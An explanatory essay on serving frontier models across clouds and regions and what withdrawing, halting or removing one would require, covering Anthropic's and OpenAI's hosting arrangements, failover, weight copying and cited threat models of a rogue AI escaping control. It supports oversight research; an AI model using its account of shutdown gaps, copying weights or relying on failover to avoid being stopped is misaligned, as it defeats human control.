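# Serving frontier AI models from many clouds and regions, and what it would take to shut one down

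## What running a frontier model takes, and what stopping it means

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models are well-known examples. People use them through an app or a programming interface, and the models run on specialized chips in data centers. The developer, the company that trained the model, often owns few of those chips and rents most of them from hosts such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. One model may therefore be running in several companies' data centers, in several countries, at the same time. Developers spread a model out this way mainly to get enough chips and to keep the service running when a data center fails. This arrangement also complicates the question of how someone would stop a model if they had to, which matters to AI safety.

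One common argument is that advanced AI can be switched off because it needs large data centers, which are easy to find. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, give a careful version of this argument in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a catalog of the tools governments would need for a coordinated halt to dangerous AI. In an appendix on emergencies, they call shutdown "relatively technically straightforward" if the AI systems are contained to data centers. If a system has spread to personal computers, they write, shutting it down may not be feasible at all. The drastic measures they list for further research in that case are blacking out parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic weapons and pervasive cyber weapons.

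Barnett and colleagues give their top grade for readiness to control at the level of the data center, including kill switches for chips, which means that no technological hurdle stands in the way. Control of consumer computers gets the lowest grade. Authorities must also know where the chips are before they can shut them off, so Barnett and colleagues suggest that a future regime gather AI chips into a small number of registered data centers. Companies do not run their models that way today.

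The opposing answer is that a model running in many places has no single switch. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that switching off works well for a model on known machines. But they say that relying on it assumes people can spot the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and stop those machines without causing something worse. AI services, like many digital services, can run across several data centers, organizations and jurisdictions. Stopping one copy of a model then ends the wider activity only if the other copies depend on it or someone can stop them too. Sienicki and Sienicki think coordinated authority and tested shutdown procedures could still be enough to control such a system, provided that people judge these measures against the whole system. Their argument is conceptual and includes no count of the data centers behind any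 real model.

Michael Vermeer, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, considered a much worse situation, in which an AI has escaped human control and spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), he asked what the United States could do about it alone and at short notice. He found that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective. He left out cutting the power to data centers because he was looking for options with global reach.

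These positions conflict less than they appear to. Barnett and colleagues call shutdown straightforward if the system is still inside data centers, while Vermeer assumes it has already left them. An ordinary commercial model falls between the two cases because it runs inside data centers, but in many of them, with different owners and under different governments. How hard it is to stop depends on what hardware a copy needs, how many copies there are, and what "stop" means.

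### One request, from the user to the chip

Suppose someone in Madrid asks a chatbot to shorten a letter. The app sends the letter to an internet address belonging to the developer or a cloud company. There it reaches the *control plane*, the shared software that decides who may use a service and where requests go. This software checks that the account exists, has permission to use the model, and has not gone over its limit. None of this needs an AI chip. If a check fails, the user sees an error message and the letter goes no further.

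If the checks succeed, the software sends the request to a *region*, a cloud company's named cluster of data centers in one area, such as Northern Virginia. The request from the user in Madrid might go to a region in Spain or to one across the Atlantic. Some services offer a *global endpoint*, a single address for the model that lets the cloud choose the region. The user then can't tell from the address which country the answer comes from.

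A region usually contains several *availability zones*. Each zone is one or more data centers with its own power and network, designed to fail independently of the others so that a fire in one zone leaves the rest working. A *site* is a single building or campus that somebody could switch off as a unit. When a zone or region can't handle its work, the cloud can send that work to another one. This is called *failover*, and it helps only if the other zone or region has spare capacity, or *headroom*.

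Inside the data center, the letter reaches a front end, a program that passes requests to the machines running the model. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running one large model on the company's chips, calls these machines workers. Each worker loads the *weights*, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model. Training produced that file earlier, at great expense. Using the weights to answer a request is called *inference*. The software splits the letter into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The chips then combine those tokens with the weights to compute the answer one token at a time until it is complete.

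A *running copy* of a model is a set of chips that has the weights loaded and can answer requests. A copy in Spain and a copy in Virginia contain the same weights, and neither needs the other to work. Answering a request does not change the weights. Even a long conversation doesn't tie the user to one copy, because the app can resend the earlier messages each time. In the model card for *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI tells programmers to pass back the model's earlier replies in full, including its reasoning, with every new message. Another copy can therefore continue the conversation if the first one fails or is deliberately switched off, so switching off one copy does little to stop the model.

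### How much memory one copy needs

The chips have to hold all of the weights in their own fast memory, so the size of the weights determines how much hardware a copy needs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, but Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a reasonable stand-in. It is an *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone may download and run, and it was the largest in the world when Moonshot released the weights in July 2026, according to *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026). Its performance was also close to that of the closed models of that summer. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, Moonshot AI reports scores of 88.3 for Kimi K3, 88.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

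The basic formula is short:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one of the learned numbers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them and stores most of them in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. Four bits are half a byte, which gives

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes (TB).

The format also keeps one 8-bit scaling factor for every block of 32 numbers. That adds a quarter of a bit per parameter and brings the total to about 1.49 TB. The actual file is about 1.56 TB, according to Lambda, a cloud company that runs the model, probably because Moonshot stores some parts of the model more precisely. At two bytes per parameter, a common format for uncompressed weights, the same model would take 5.6 TB.

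Kimi K3 uses only a small part of this file at a time. The file contains many blocks of weights called experts, and each token passes through 16 out of 896. Computing each token uses about 104 billion parameters, less than 4 percent of the total. This saves a lot of computation but much less memory, because the next token may need different experts, which have to be ready.

A copy needs working memory in addition to the weights. Most of this memory stores intermediate results for each conversation, so that the chips don't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. Longer conversations and more simultaneous users increase the amount needed. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a recipe for running the model with a popular open-source program, estimates that weights and overhead together need at least 1.68 TB. Yotta Labs (2026), an AI computing company, suggests starting from about 2 TB for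 real traffic.

The DGX B300, a current server from the chip designer NVIDIA, has eight AI chips. Its manual lists 2.3 TB of chip memory (8 × 288 GB), while NVIDIA's product page lists 2.1 TB. One copy of Kimi K3 fits in either amount. The server is 44 centimeters tall, weighs 168 kilograms and draws 14.5 kilowatts. Eight of NVIDIA's older H200 chips hold only 1.13 TB in total, so the vLLM recipe joins two eight-chip servers to run one copy.

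The next step up is a rack, a cabinet of connected machines. The current Vera Rubin NVL72 from NVIDIA has 72 chips and 20.7 TB of chip memory. The company also describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of the same chips. With eight chips to a copy, the arithmetic comes out like this:

| Hardware | AI chips | Chip memory | Copies of Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H200 server (older) | 8 | 1.13 TB | half of one |
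| DGX B300 server | 8 | 2.1 to 2.3 TB | 1 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 | 20.7 TB | 9 |
| 100-megawatt site | 40,000 | about 12,000 TB | 5,000 |

The last figure is an upper limit, since a real site would use many of its chips for other models and other work. The closed models may also be larger than Kimi K3, but even a model with ten trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need only 10 TB for its weights, about half the memory of one rack.

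The claim that advanced AI needs large data centers is true of training a frontier model and of serving the public, which both take a very large number of chips. Running a single copy takes one server or one rack, with suitable power and cooling. This supports Barnett and colleagues in one respect, because a 168-kilogram machine drawing 14.5 kilowatts is nothing like a personal computer, and a model of this size can't easily spread through people's homes. But a model "contained to data centers" could still be in a very small one. On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA presented a plan with the manufacturer Foxconn to deliver seven Vera Rubin racks inside one container, ready to run in as little as 14 days on prepared ground. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, reported that such an installation has until now taken about six months. Seven racks could hold 63 copies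 of Kimi K3.

### From one copy to millions of users

A copy can work on many requests at once because its chips can use the same loaded weights for all of them, but the number is limited. The vLLM recipe's optional setup for faster answers caps a copy at 32 simultaneous requests on NVIDIA chips and 128 on chips from its rival AMD. A service with 100,000 requests in progress would need 3,125 copies, or 25,000 chips, at 32 requests per copy, and about 780 copies, or roughly 6,250 chips, at 128. These are starting settings for one model, and a large operator would tune its machines to do better, so the figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Still, a service with millions of users needs hundreds or thousands of copies, while a single private user needs one.

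Operators can also run each copy on more chips. Moonshot recommends 64 or more for serving Kimi K3 to the public, according to Yotta Labs. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves more memory for conversations, so each copy can serve more people. Sixty-four chips still fit in one 72-chip rack. The number of copies at a site therefore depends partly on how big each one is. A site might give users the same service with a thousand small copies or a hundred big ones, and the choice makes no difference to someone who wants to switch the site off.

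NVIDIA now ships more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, 박 reported. That is about 72,000 chips, enough to run 9,000 copies of Kimi K3 on eight chips each. In November 2026 such racks were already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, according to *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*, a Chinese news item from TMTPost on NVIDIA's results. A developer that wants a large share of the newest chips will probably need more than one host.

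### Withdrawal, halt and removal

People use "shutting down a model" for at least three different acts, and they differ a lot in how much they leave behind.

The mildest is *withdrawal*, in which the service refuses requests for the model but the weights and the machines stay where they are. An operator does this in the control plane, where the Madrid user's account was checked. One change there can cover every region that the control plane governs, so withdrawal is the nearest thing to a single switch. But if two cloud companies offer the model through separate control planes, each has to make the change, or the developer needs a way to cut off both.

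After a withdrawal, copies of the model can remain loaded and ready to run. The developer's staff may still be able to use them, and automated jobs that don't go through the customer interface may continue. The operator can restore the service by changing the setting back. Withdrawal may be enough if the concern is customer misuse, but it does little about anything the model might be doing by itself inside the company's systems.

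A *halt* goes further and stops the computation on the machines. Barnett and colleagues mean this kind of stop when they write about shutting down a data center. The operator can end the program or cut the power remotely, because the DGX B300 has a built-in controller for managing the machine from a distance. Cutting the power from outside takes some care, because the NVIDIA manual lists twelve power supplies in the standard version and the server can run on six.

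Cutting the power clears the weights from the chips' memory but not from the drives. The same server has eight drives with a total of 30.7 TB, enough for nineteen copies of the Kimi K3 file, and the host will usually have the file in central storage as well. To start again, the operator restores power and loads the weights. The first launch can take tens of minutes, according to NVIDIA. A halt therefore lasts only as long as someone keeps the machines off or controls who may restart them.

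Failover can also keep a model available after it is halted at one site. Cloud companies built their systems to treat a dead site as an accident and move its work elsewhere, so users may notice nothing if the other sites have spare capacity. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that backup capacity can keep essential services going through a shutdown, but that extra copies of the dangerous process make it harder to interrupt. Halting the model everywhere requires reaching every host that runs it and preventing new copies from starting on other machines.

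*Removal* means deleting the weights, or locking them away, everywhere they are stored. That includes the developer's storage, each host's storage in each region, the drives inside servers, and any backups. Locking can be quick where the equipment allows it. For example, the DGX B300's eight large drives encrypt their contents, so destroying a drive's key makes its data unreadable without erasing it.

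Removal fails if even one copy of the weights is missed. Kimi K3's 1.56 TB would fit on an ordinary 2 TB drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it to another country in about 21 minutes. Removal is also hard to prove, because an inspector has no way to measure whether someone kept a copy, whereas a halt can be checked from a site's power use. Barnett and colleagues therefore emphasize keeping weights secure, and they judge that the necessary security still needs significant effort in practice. It is too late to secure Kimi K3's weights, since anyone could download them, and removing the model would mean reaching everyone who did.

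A developer can also train a similar model after the first is removed, if it still has the chips, training data, code and staff. Doing so would take as much time and computing as the first one took.

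## Where Anthropic's Claude models run

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops Claude, sells its models directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The models are much the same on each service, but the services differ in who runs the software on the chips, and so in who can stop it.

A single answer from Claude can involve three companies. One owns the machine, another runs the model on it, and a third checks the customer's account and sends the bill. The second company, the operator, loads the weights, starts the program and can end it. The companies' announcements often use *data processor*, a term from privacy law, for the company that handles a customer's text on the customer's behalf, which is usually the operator.

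### Who operates each service

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, operates Claude on Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several developers. In *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic names AWS as the data processor for Bedrock and places the service inside the "AWS boundary", so a customer's text stays within Amazon's systems. Those systems must also hold the model's weights. Amazon's computing for Anthropic relies on Trainium, an AI chip Amazon designs, and most Bedrock requests probably run on it.

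The Claude Platform on AWS has a similar name, but Anthropic operates it and processes the data outside the AWS boundary. Customers sign in with their AWS accounts and pay through their AWS bill, but Amazon's role may end there. Their requests could run on machines in another company's data center.

Microsoft Foundry, the model service on Microsoft's Azure cloud, offers Claude in two versions. In the version "hosted on Azure", Microsoft provides the machines and Anthropic runs inference on them, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Microsoft describes the same roles and adds that Anthropic guarantees the level of service. The machines use NVIDIA's GB300 chips, from the generation before Vera Rubin. The other version, "hosted on Anthropic", is for customers who need a feature or model that the Azure-hosted version doesn't have yet.

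Google Cloud sells Claude through Vertex AI, a managed service much like Amazon's. Google therefore probably operates those copies of Claude, though who does what is less clear than at Amazon and Microsoft. Google's AI chips, called TPUs, make up a large part of Anthropic's chip supply.

Anthropic operates its own app and programming interface, mostly on other companies' machines. It built software, which it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", to decide which jobs run on which chips at which cloud provider. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, lists Trainium, TPUs, and chips from NVIDIA and AMD among the hardware this software covers.

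| Service | Operator of the inference | Chips | Where customers can keep processing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's app and interface | Anthropic | Trainium, TPU, NVIDIA, AMD | US, for programmers who request it |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Not specified | US |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Probably mostly Trainium | US, Canada, Europe, Asia-Pacific |
| Google Cloud | Probably Google | Probably mostly TPU | US, Europe, Asia-Pacific |
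| Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | NVIDIA GB300 | US |

Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists the locations for the three clouds and a European option for Foundry that is "coming soon". Customers who don't mind where their requests are processed can use a global endpoint instead.

A promise to keep processing in Europe covers the customer's text and the computing done on it, but the operator can still keep copies of the model's weights elsewhere. If anything, these promises spread a model further, because a bank that insists on European processing needs a running copy in Europe. Anthropic says it offers similar guarantees in places including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Australia, and each one puts copies under another government's jurisdiction.

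### Who can switch a copy off

To halt one of its models, Anthropic could end the programs behind its own app, the Claude Platform on AWS, and Foundry without anyone's permission, because it operates all three. On Bedrock it would need Amazon to act, though Amazon might well agree within minutes. On Google Cloud it would probably need Google to act.

Amazon can halt every copy of Claude on Bedrock without asking Anthropic. This would not affect the copies on Azure or any that Anthropic runs elsewhere. Amazon could also refuse AWS logins for the Claude Platform, which would lock out customers who sign in that way, but the copies behind the service would keep serving other customers.

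Anthropic runs the model on Azure, but Microsoft checks customers' accounts and provides the machines. Microsoft can therefore withdraw the model by blocking customers' access, or halt it by cutting power to the machines. Every host has this physical control over its machines, whatever the contract says about who operates the model.

Anthropic can therefore use software to reach more copies of Claude than any other company can, but probably not all of them. Each host can reach, at most, the copies it runs.

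### What is running and what is only on paper

The fullest public record of Anthropic's suppliers is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies publish before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on October 26, 2026, and has amended it several times since. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), the November 10 version lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing and extending to 2045.

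Most of that $900.9 billion is for computing that Anthropic does not have yet, so the total is a poor guide to how many copies of Claude exist today. Only $70.7 billion, about 8 percent, falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, and at that rate the full amount would last almost 23 years.

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Main chips |
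| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | TPU |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Trainium |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | NVIDIA |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | NVIDIA |

The figures for the first three suppliers come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the machines. The contracts with Google and Amazon are already in force. The minimum for Microsoft began only in November 2026, and Anthropic may cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. Sean also notes that Microsoft rents some of its AI chips from other companies and that part of this capacity is late. An Azure customer's request may therefore run in a building that Microsoft doesn't own,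 though it isn't known whether any of the rented chips are for Claude.

Power figures give a better sense of the physical scale, though the available ones come from a weaker source. *meet the father of claude*, on the investment site inter.capital, lists up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity from Amazon and about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs from Google and the chip company Broadcom. Five gigawatts would power fifty of the 100-megawatt sites NVIDIA describes. But that figure is the maximum over a ten-year contract, and the TPUs only start arriving in 2027.

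Other deals are even less certain. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a draft of the filing that puts the deals with Lambda and the British cloud company Nscale at up to $86 billion. Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to find the financing, and $34.9 billion of the Lambda deal ends if Lambda can't secure the lease on a building, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found in the November 2 amendment. According to that amendment, $213.8 billion of commitments, about a quarter of the total at the time, can be terminated or depend on conditions such as financing, buildings or permits. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of this by the end of September 2027.

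Anthropic is also arranging its own data centers, in a program it calls Anthropic Direct. Its partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the computing from them. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Broadcom leases chips to an Anthropic subsidiary and accepts up to $42 billion of the rent as loans. Anthropic announced an earlier project with a similar purpose in November 2025, a $50 billion plan to build data centers in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a company that sets up computing sites for AI developers. It expected the first to open during 2026.

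Anthropic's "own" data centers will still involve a landlord, a company that runs the building, and sometimes a separate owner for the chips. Anthropic would run the inference, but whoever manages the site could cut the power. Using these sites removes the big clouds but adds smaller companies that an outsider would have to identify before asking them to switch anything off.

### Serving, training and ordinary computing

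Anthropic uses this capacity to train new models and run experiments as well as to serve customers, and it can move many of its AI chips between the two uses. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that serving tokens to customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's total computing and infrastructure bill for those six months was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If the two figures are comparable, serving paying customers accounted for about 27 percent of the bill, and training and research probably accounted for most of the rest.

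A halt or removal would also have to cover the research machines, because researchers run copies of finished models there to do tests and produce training data.

Some of Anthropic's contracts are for computing other than running copies of Claude. Its agreement with Akamai, a company best known for delivering web pages quickly, is for CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in any computer. CPUs can handle accounts, websites and the programs that Claude uses as tools. Switching off Akamai's machines might disrupt a service built around Claude, but the model itself would keep running.

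### The SpaceX agreements

SpaceX became one of Anthropic's largest suppliers within a few months. In February 2026 it bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which owned the Colossus data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. On May 6 Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, which has more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 NVIDIA chips. By June the deal covered about 325,000 chips at Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus II. One copy of Kimi K3 needs sixteen of NVIDIA's H200 chips. At sixteen chips per copy, Anthropic could run about 20,000 copies of a model that size if it used the 325,000 chips for nothing else.

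The price has also grown from the $1.25 billion a month set in June. By October, Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, after SpaceX completed delivery, which was expected in December 2026. The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft together come to roughly $34 billion a year if spread evenly over their contracts.

SpaceX may have received about half of Anthropic's computing spending in the third quarter. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing that quarter, a little over half of its computing total, and SpaceX earned about $5.03 billion from a client it calls only "Customer B". Bloomberg identified that client as Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors point out how closely the two sums match, but neither company's filing connects them.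 Even if they are the same payments, SpaceX's share of the chips would be less than half, because Anthropic says its short-term computing costs "significantly more" than long-term computing.

If so, a large part of Anthropic's computing in 2026 was in one metropolitan area, Memphis, and Claude was spread less evenly than its long list of suppliers might suggest. Losing that capacity wouldn't shut Claude down, but the remaining sites might struggle to take over the work.

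These sites also have other users. SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II in May, according to its share prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026). Cutting power to the whole site would stop that training as well as Claude. To stop Claude alone, SpaceX would have to shut down only the machines Anthropic uses.

Either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their computing agreements on 90 days' notice, but only after an initial period. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compares the two companies' filings and finds that the terms have changed since June. At first, either company could give notice after three months. Under the later agreements, neither can give notice until the initial periods end, in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other, so the agreements could end in early April and at the end of May 2027 at the earliest. The amendment of November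 10 still included the notice clause, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026).

The clause is mainly useful for bargaining. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that if data center capacity becomes scarce, SpaceX could give notice and then offer Anthropic a new contract at two or three times the price. Musk replied that SpaceX also bears risk, since it would earn less if computing became cheap and plentiful, as 凤凰网 reports in *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). Neither was talking about safety, and the clause would be nearly useless for stopping a dangerous model because it gives Anthropic three months to move the work to another host.

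### Whether a host may cut Anthropic off at once

The other big contracts are harder for Anthropic to leave. It can cancel its agreement with Amazon only if Amazon seriously breaks it and fails to fix the problem. The Microsoft agreement has a similar rule, apart from the exception for late capacity. These terms limit when Anthropic, the customer, can cancel, but they don't settle whether Amazon or Microsoft may suspend the service, for example after a security breach or on a government's order.

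Ordinary cloud contracts usually allow the provider to suspend a customer who endangers its systems or breaks the law, and Anthropic's may too, but the public documents give little evidence either way. Rijo's inventory of the 33 exhibits attached to Anthropic's filing includes a chip lease and financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but no hosting contract. Large parts of the commercial agreements are blacked out. SpaceX told the American securities regulator in June that it didn't need to file its Anthropic agreements.

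A host without a contractual right to suspend service could still switch off its machines, but it might owe Anthropic damages afterwards. That risk could make the host hesitate in an emergency if it had to weigh an uncertain danger against a contract worth tens of billions of dollars. A lawful government order would probably reduce that worry.

### Why Anthropic uses so many hosts

Anthropic uses several suppliers mainly because no single one has enough chips. In its S-1, it describes the market for computing as "intensely competitive" and lists a shortage as a risk to the business. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that paying extra for computing at short notice was one of the two main causes of the company's $567 million operating loss in the third quarter.

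Anthropic also sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft because many large companies already keep their data with one of them. Their security staff have approved those systems, so the companies can buy Claude there without having to approve a new supplier. Some have promised a cloud company a minimum amount of spending, and what they pay for Claude through AWS or Azure can count toward it.

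Anthropic also wants to avoid depending on any one company, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which host its models, also compete with it in AI, own stakes in it and use its models. Google and Amazon are its largest suppliers and also resell Claude, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. In its S-1, Anthropic warns that the three clouds could "prioritize their own compute needs" or learn about its plans from what it orders. Anthropic can switch suppliers more easily because Claude runs on several kinds of chips, though it says the software for this took years of significant investment.

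The remaining reason is reliability. Anthropic recommends global endpoints to customers who want maximum availability, because requests can go to another region when one is full.

Anthropic does not list evading a shutdown among its reasons for running Claude across many clouds and regions, and the commercial reasons it gives are enough to explain the choice. But its orchestration software, like failover, could still keep Claude running through a shutdown by moving a closed site's work elsewhere, unless Anthropic configures it not to.

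## Where OpenAI's and Google's models run

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, depended on a single cloud company for years. It now has contracts for machines with at least six companies, and three of those also offer its models to their own customers. Google does nearly everything itself. It develops the Gemini models, designs the chips they run on and owns the cloud that serves them. Both companies' models may run at many sites, but several companies would have to cooperate to stop OpenAI's models, while stopping Gemini would depend mostly on Google.

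### How OpenAI left a single cloud

OpenAI's exclusive partnership with Microsoft goes back to 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI came to train and run its models on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and companies that wanted those models from a cloud provider had to get them from Microsoft.

The restriction on computing was the first to end, because OpenAI wanted more chips than Microsoft was supplying. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide new capacity and kept only a right of first refusal. During that year OpenAI signed contracts worth up to $22.4 billion with CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. It also agreed to a five-year deal with Oracle, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s models are now available everywhere* puts at $300 billion. In November 2025 OpenAI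 committed $38 billion to Amazon, and in February 2026 it promised to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years, using two gigawatts of capacity.

Microsoft still had the exclusive right to resell OpenAI's models. Amazon could rent OpenAI the machines behind ChatGPT, but it could offer its own customers only OpenAI's open-weight models, according to Claw Times' *OpenAI Models, Codex, and Managed Agents Launch on Amazon Bedrock*. The Next Web reports that Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, went to Microsoft for AI services because no other cloud had OpenAI's models.

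Microsoft and OpenAI ended this arrangement on April 27, 2026. Microsoft says the amended agreement lets OpenAI serve all its products through any cloud provider. Azure remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner" and gets new products first, unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. In return, OpenAI gave up its share of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI's models, as Axios notes in *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers*.

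The next day Amazon opened a limited preview of OpenAI's models on Bedrock, starting with GPT-5.4. The models became generally available there in early June.

Azure has had only a short head start over Amazon in offering OpenAI's latest models. *GPT-6 Astra* (Sweetman and Moneypenny, 2026) reports that Microsoft began offering that model to a limited group of customers on September 3. Amazon launched it on September 8. OpenAI released its current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, and by the next morning ModelIndex.ai's price tracker, *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), listed it on both clouds. The "8 providers" the tracker advertises are eight price options from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft.

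### Renting machines and reselling a model

"Multi-cloud" covers two arrangements that affect a shutdown differently. In a rental, OpenAI loads its weights onto machines it rents from another company and runs its own service there. A ChatGPT user deals only with OpenAI and can't tell whose machines produced the answer. In a resale, the cloud company offers the model in its own store, checks customers' accounts in its own control plane and processes their requests.

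Microsoft and Amazon have cloud deals with OpenAI and offer its models to their own customers, and Google has started to do the same. Google already had a cloud deal with OpenAI before Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement in April, as Foley points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026). On October 21, 2026, it opened a preview of three OpenAI models for its customers.

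| Company | Rents machines to OpenAI | OpenAI models it offers its own customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Yes | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and others |
| Amazon | Yes | GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Google | Yes | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna (preview) |
| Oracle | Yes | None listed for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| CoreWeave | Yes | None listed for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| TensorWave | From 2027 | None listed for GPT-6.2 Astra |

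Amazon's range comes from AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds cross-Region OpenAI model access for Canadian organizations* (2026) and the price tracker. According to OpenAI (2026), Amazon has also offered eligible customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding security flaws, since December 1.

Google's preview is much smaller. It is invitation-only, and customers may use the models for development and internal testing but not in live products, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026). Google Cloud processes the requests, as Pogorelec reports in *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026). When the preview launched, OpenAI planned to make the models generally available within weeks.

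OpenAI's newest supplier is TensorWave, a Las Vegas company that runs only AMD chips. In November 2026 it agreed to provide 457 megawatts of capacity for six years, according to *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* (Dina, 2026). The first part should come online in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028. If AMD's chips need about as much power as the ones in NVIDIA's 100-megawatt design, the contract would cover roughly 180,000 chips. The chips will be spread over several American sites, which neither company has named, and OpenAI will be the only customer at those sites. A shutdown would be simpler there than at SpaceX's shared sites in Memphis, because switching off a whole site would not interrupt anyone else's work, but someone would first have to find out where the sites are.

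A company can start selling access to a model without adding new copies of it. Snowflake, which sells a platform for storing and analyzing data, announced a private preview of GPT-6 Astra "within the secure Snowflake perimeter". Snowflake's platform runs on the big clouds, so its customers' requests may go to copies that another company operates.

### The copies OpenAI does not run

OpenAI can stop the copies of its models that it runs on rented machines, and it has built a central system for halting its jobs. The companies that own the machines can also stop those copies by cutting the power. To stop copies that other companies resell, OpenAI needs the seller's help, and the two main sellers are in different positions.

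Besides being a supplier, Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The published terms don't specify whether OpenAI could make Microsoft stop using a model that turned out to be dangerous. To halt its models in Foundry, OpenAI would probably have to ask Microsoft, whereas Anthropic runs Claude there itself.

Earlier contracts gave OpenAI more leverage. They tied some of Microsoft's rights to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most work as well as people can. In the version The Next Web describes, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights if OpenAI's board decided that the company had reached AGI. The April amendment removed the clause. About four months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome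 to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The clause might have let OpenAI withdraw its newest models from Microsoft, its largest reseller, but it was a commercial provision and would have worked poorly as a safety measure because Microsoft could have disputed the board's decision.

On Bedrock, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra runs on Amazon's own inference software, behind Amazon's access controls. AWS's *Take on your most ambitious work with GPT-6 Astra on Amazon Bedrock* explains how the two companies divide the safety work. Because GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity capability, automated safeguards inside Amazon's systems watch for misuse as it happens and can pause or stop it.

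Very few people can see what the model is doing there. Customers don't have to share their data with OpenAI, and protections in the chips prevent Amazon's own operators from reading requests and answers during inference. If the automated checks flag something, Amazon may keep it for up to 30 days, but a program processes it, and customers can ask Amazon to keep nothing. Companies with confidential files have good reasons to want this privacy, but if the model did something dangerous that the automated checks missed, possibly nobody at OpenAI or Amazon would notice. Amazon can end a program without reading any of the text, but as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people must spot a danger before they can switch it off.

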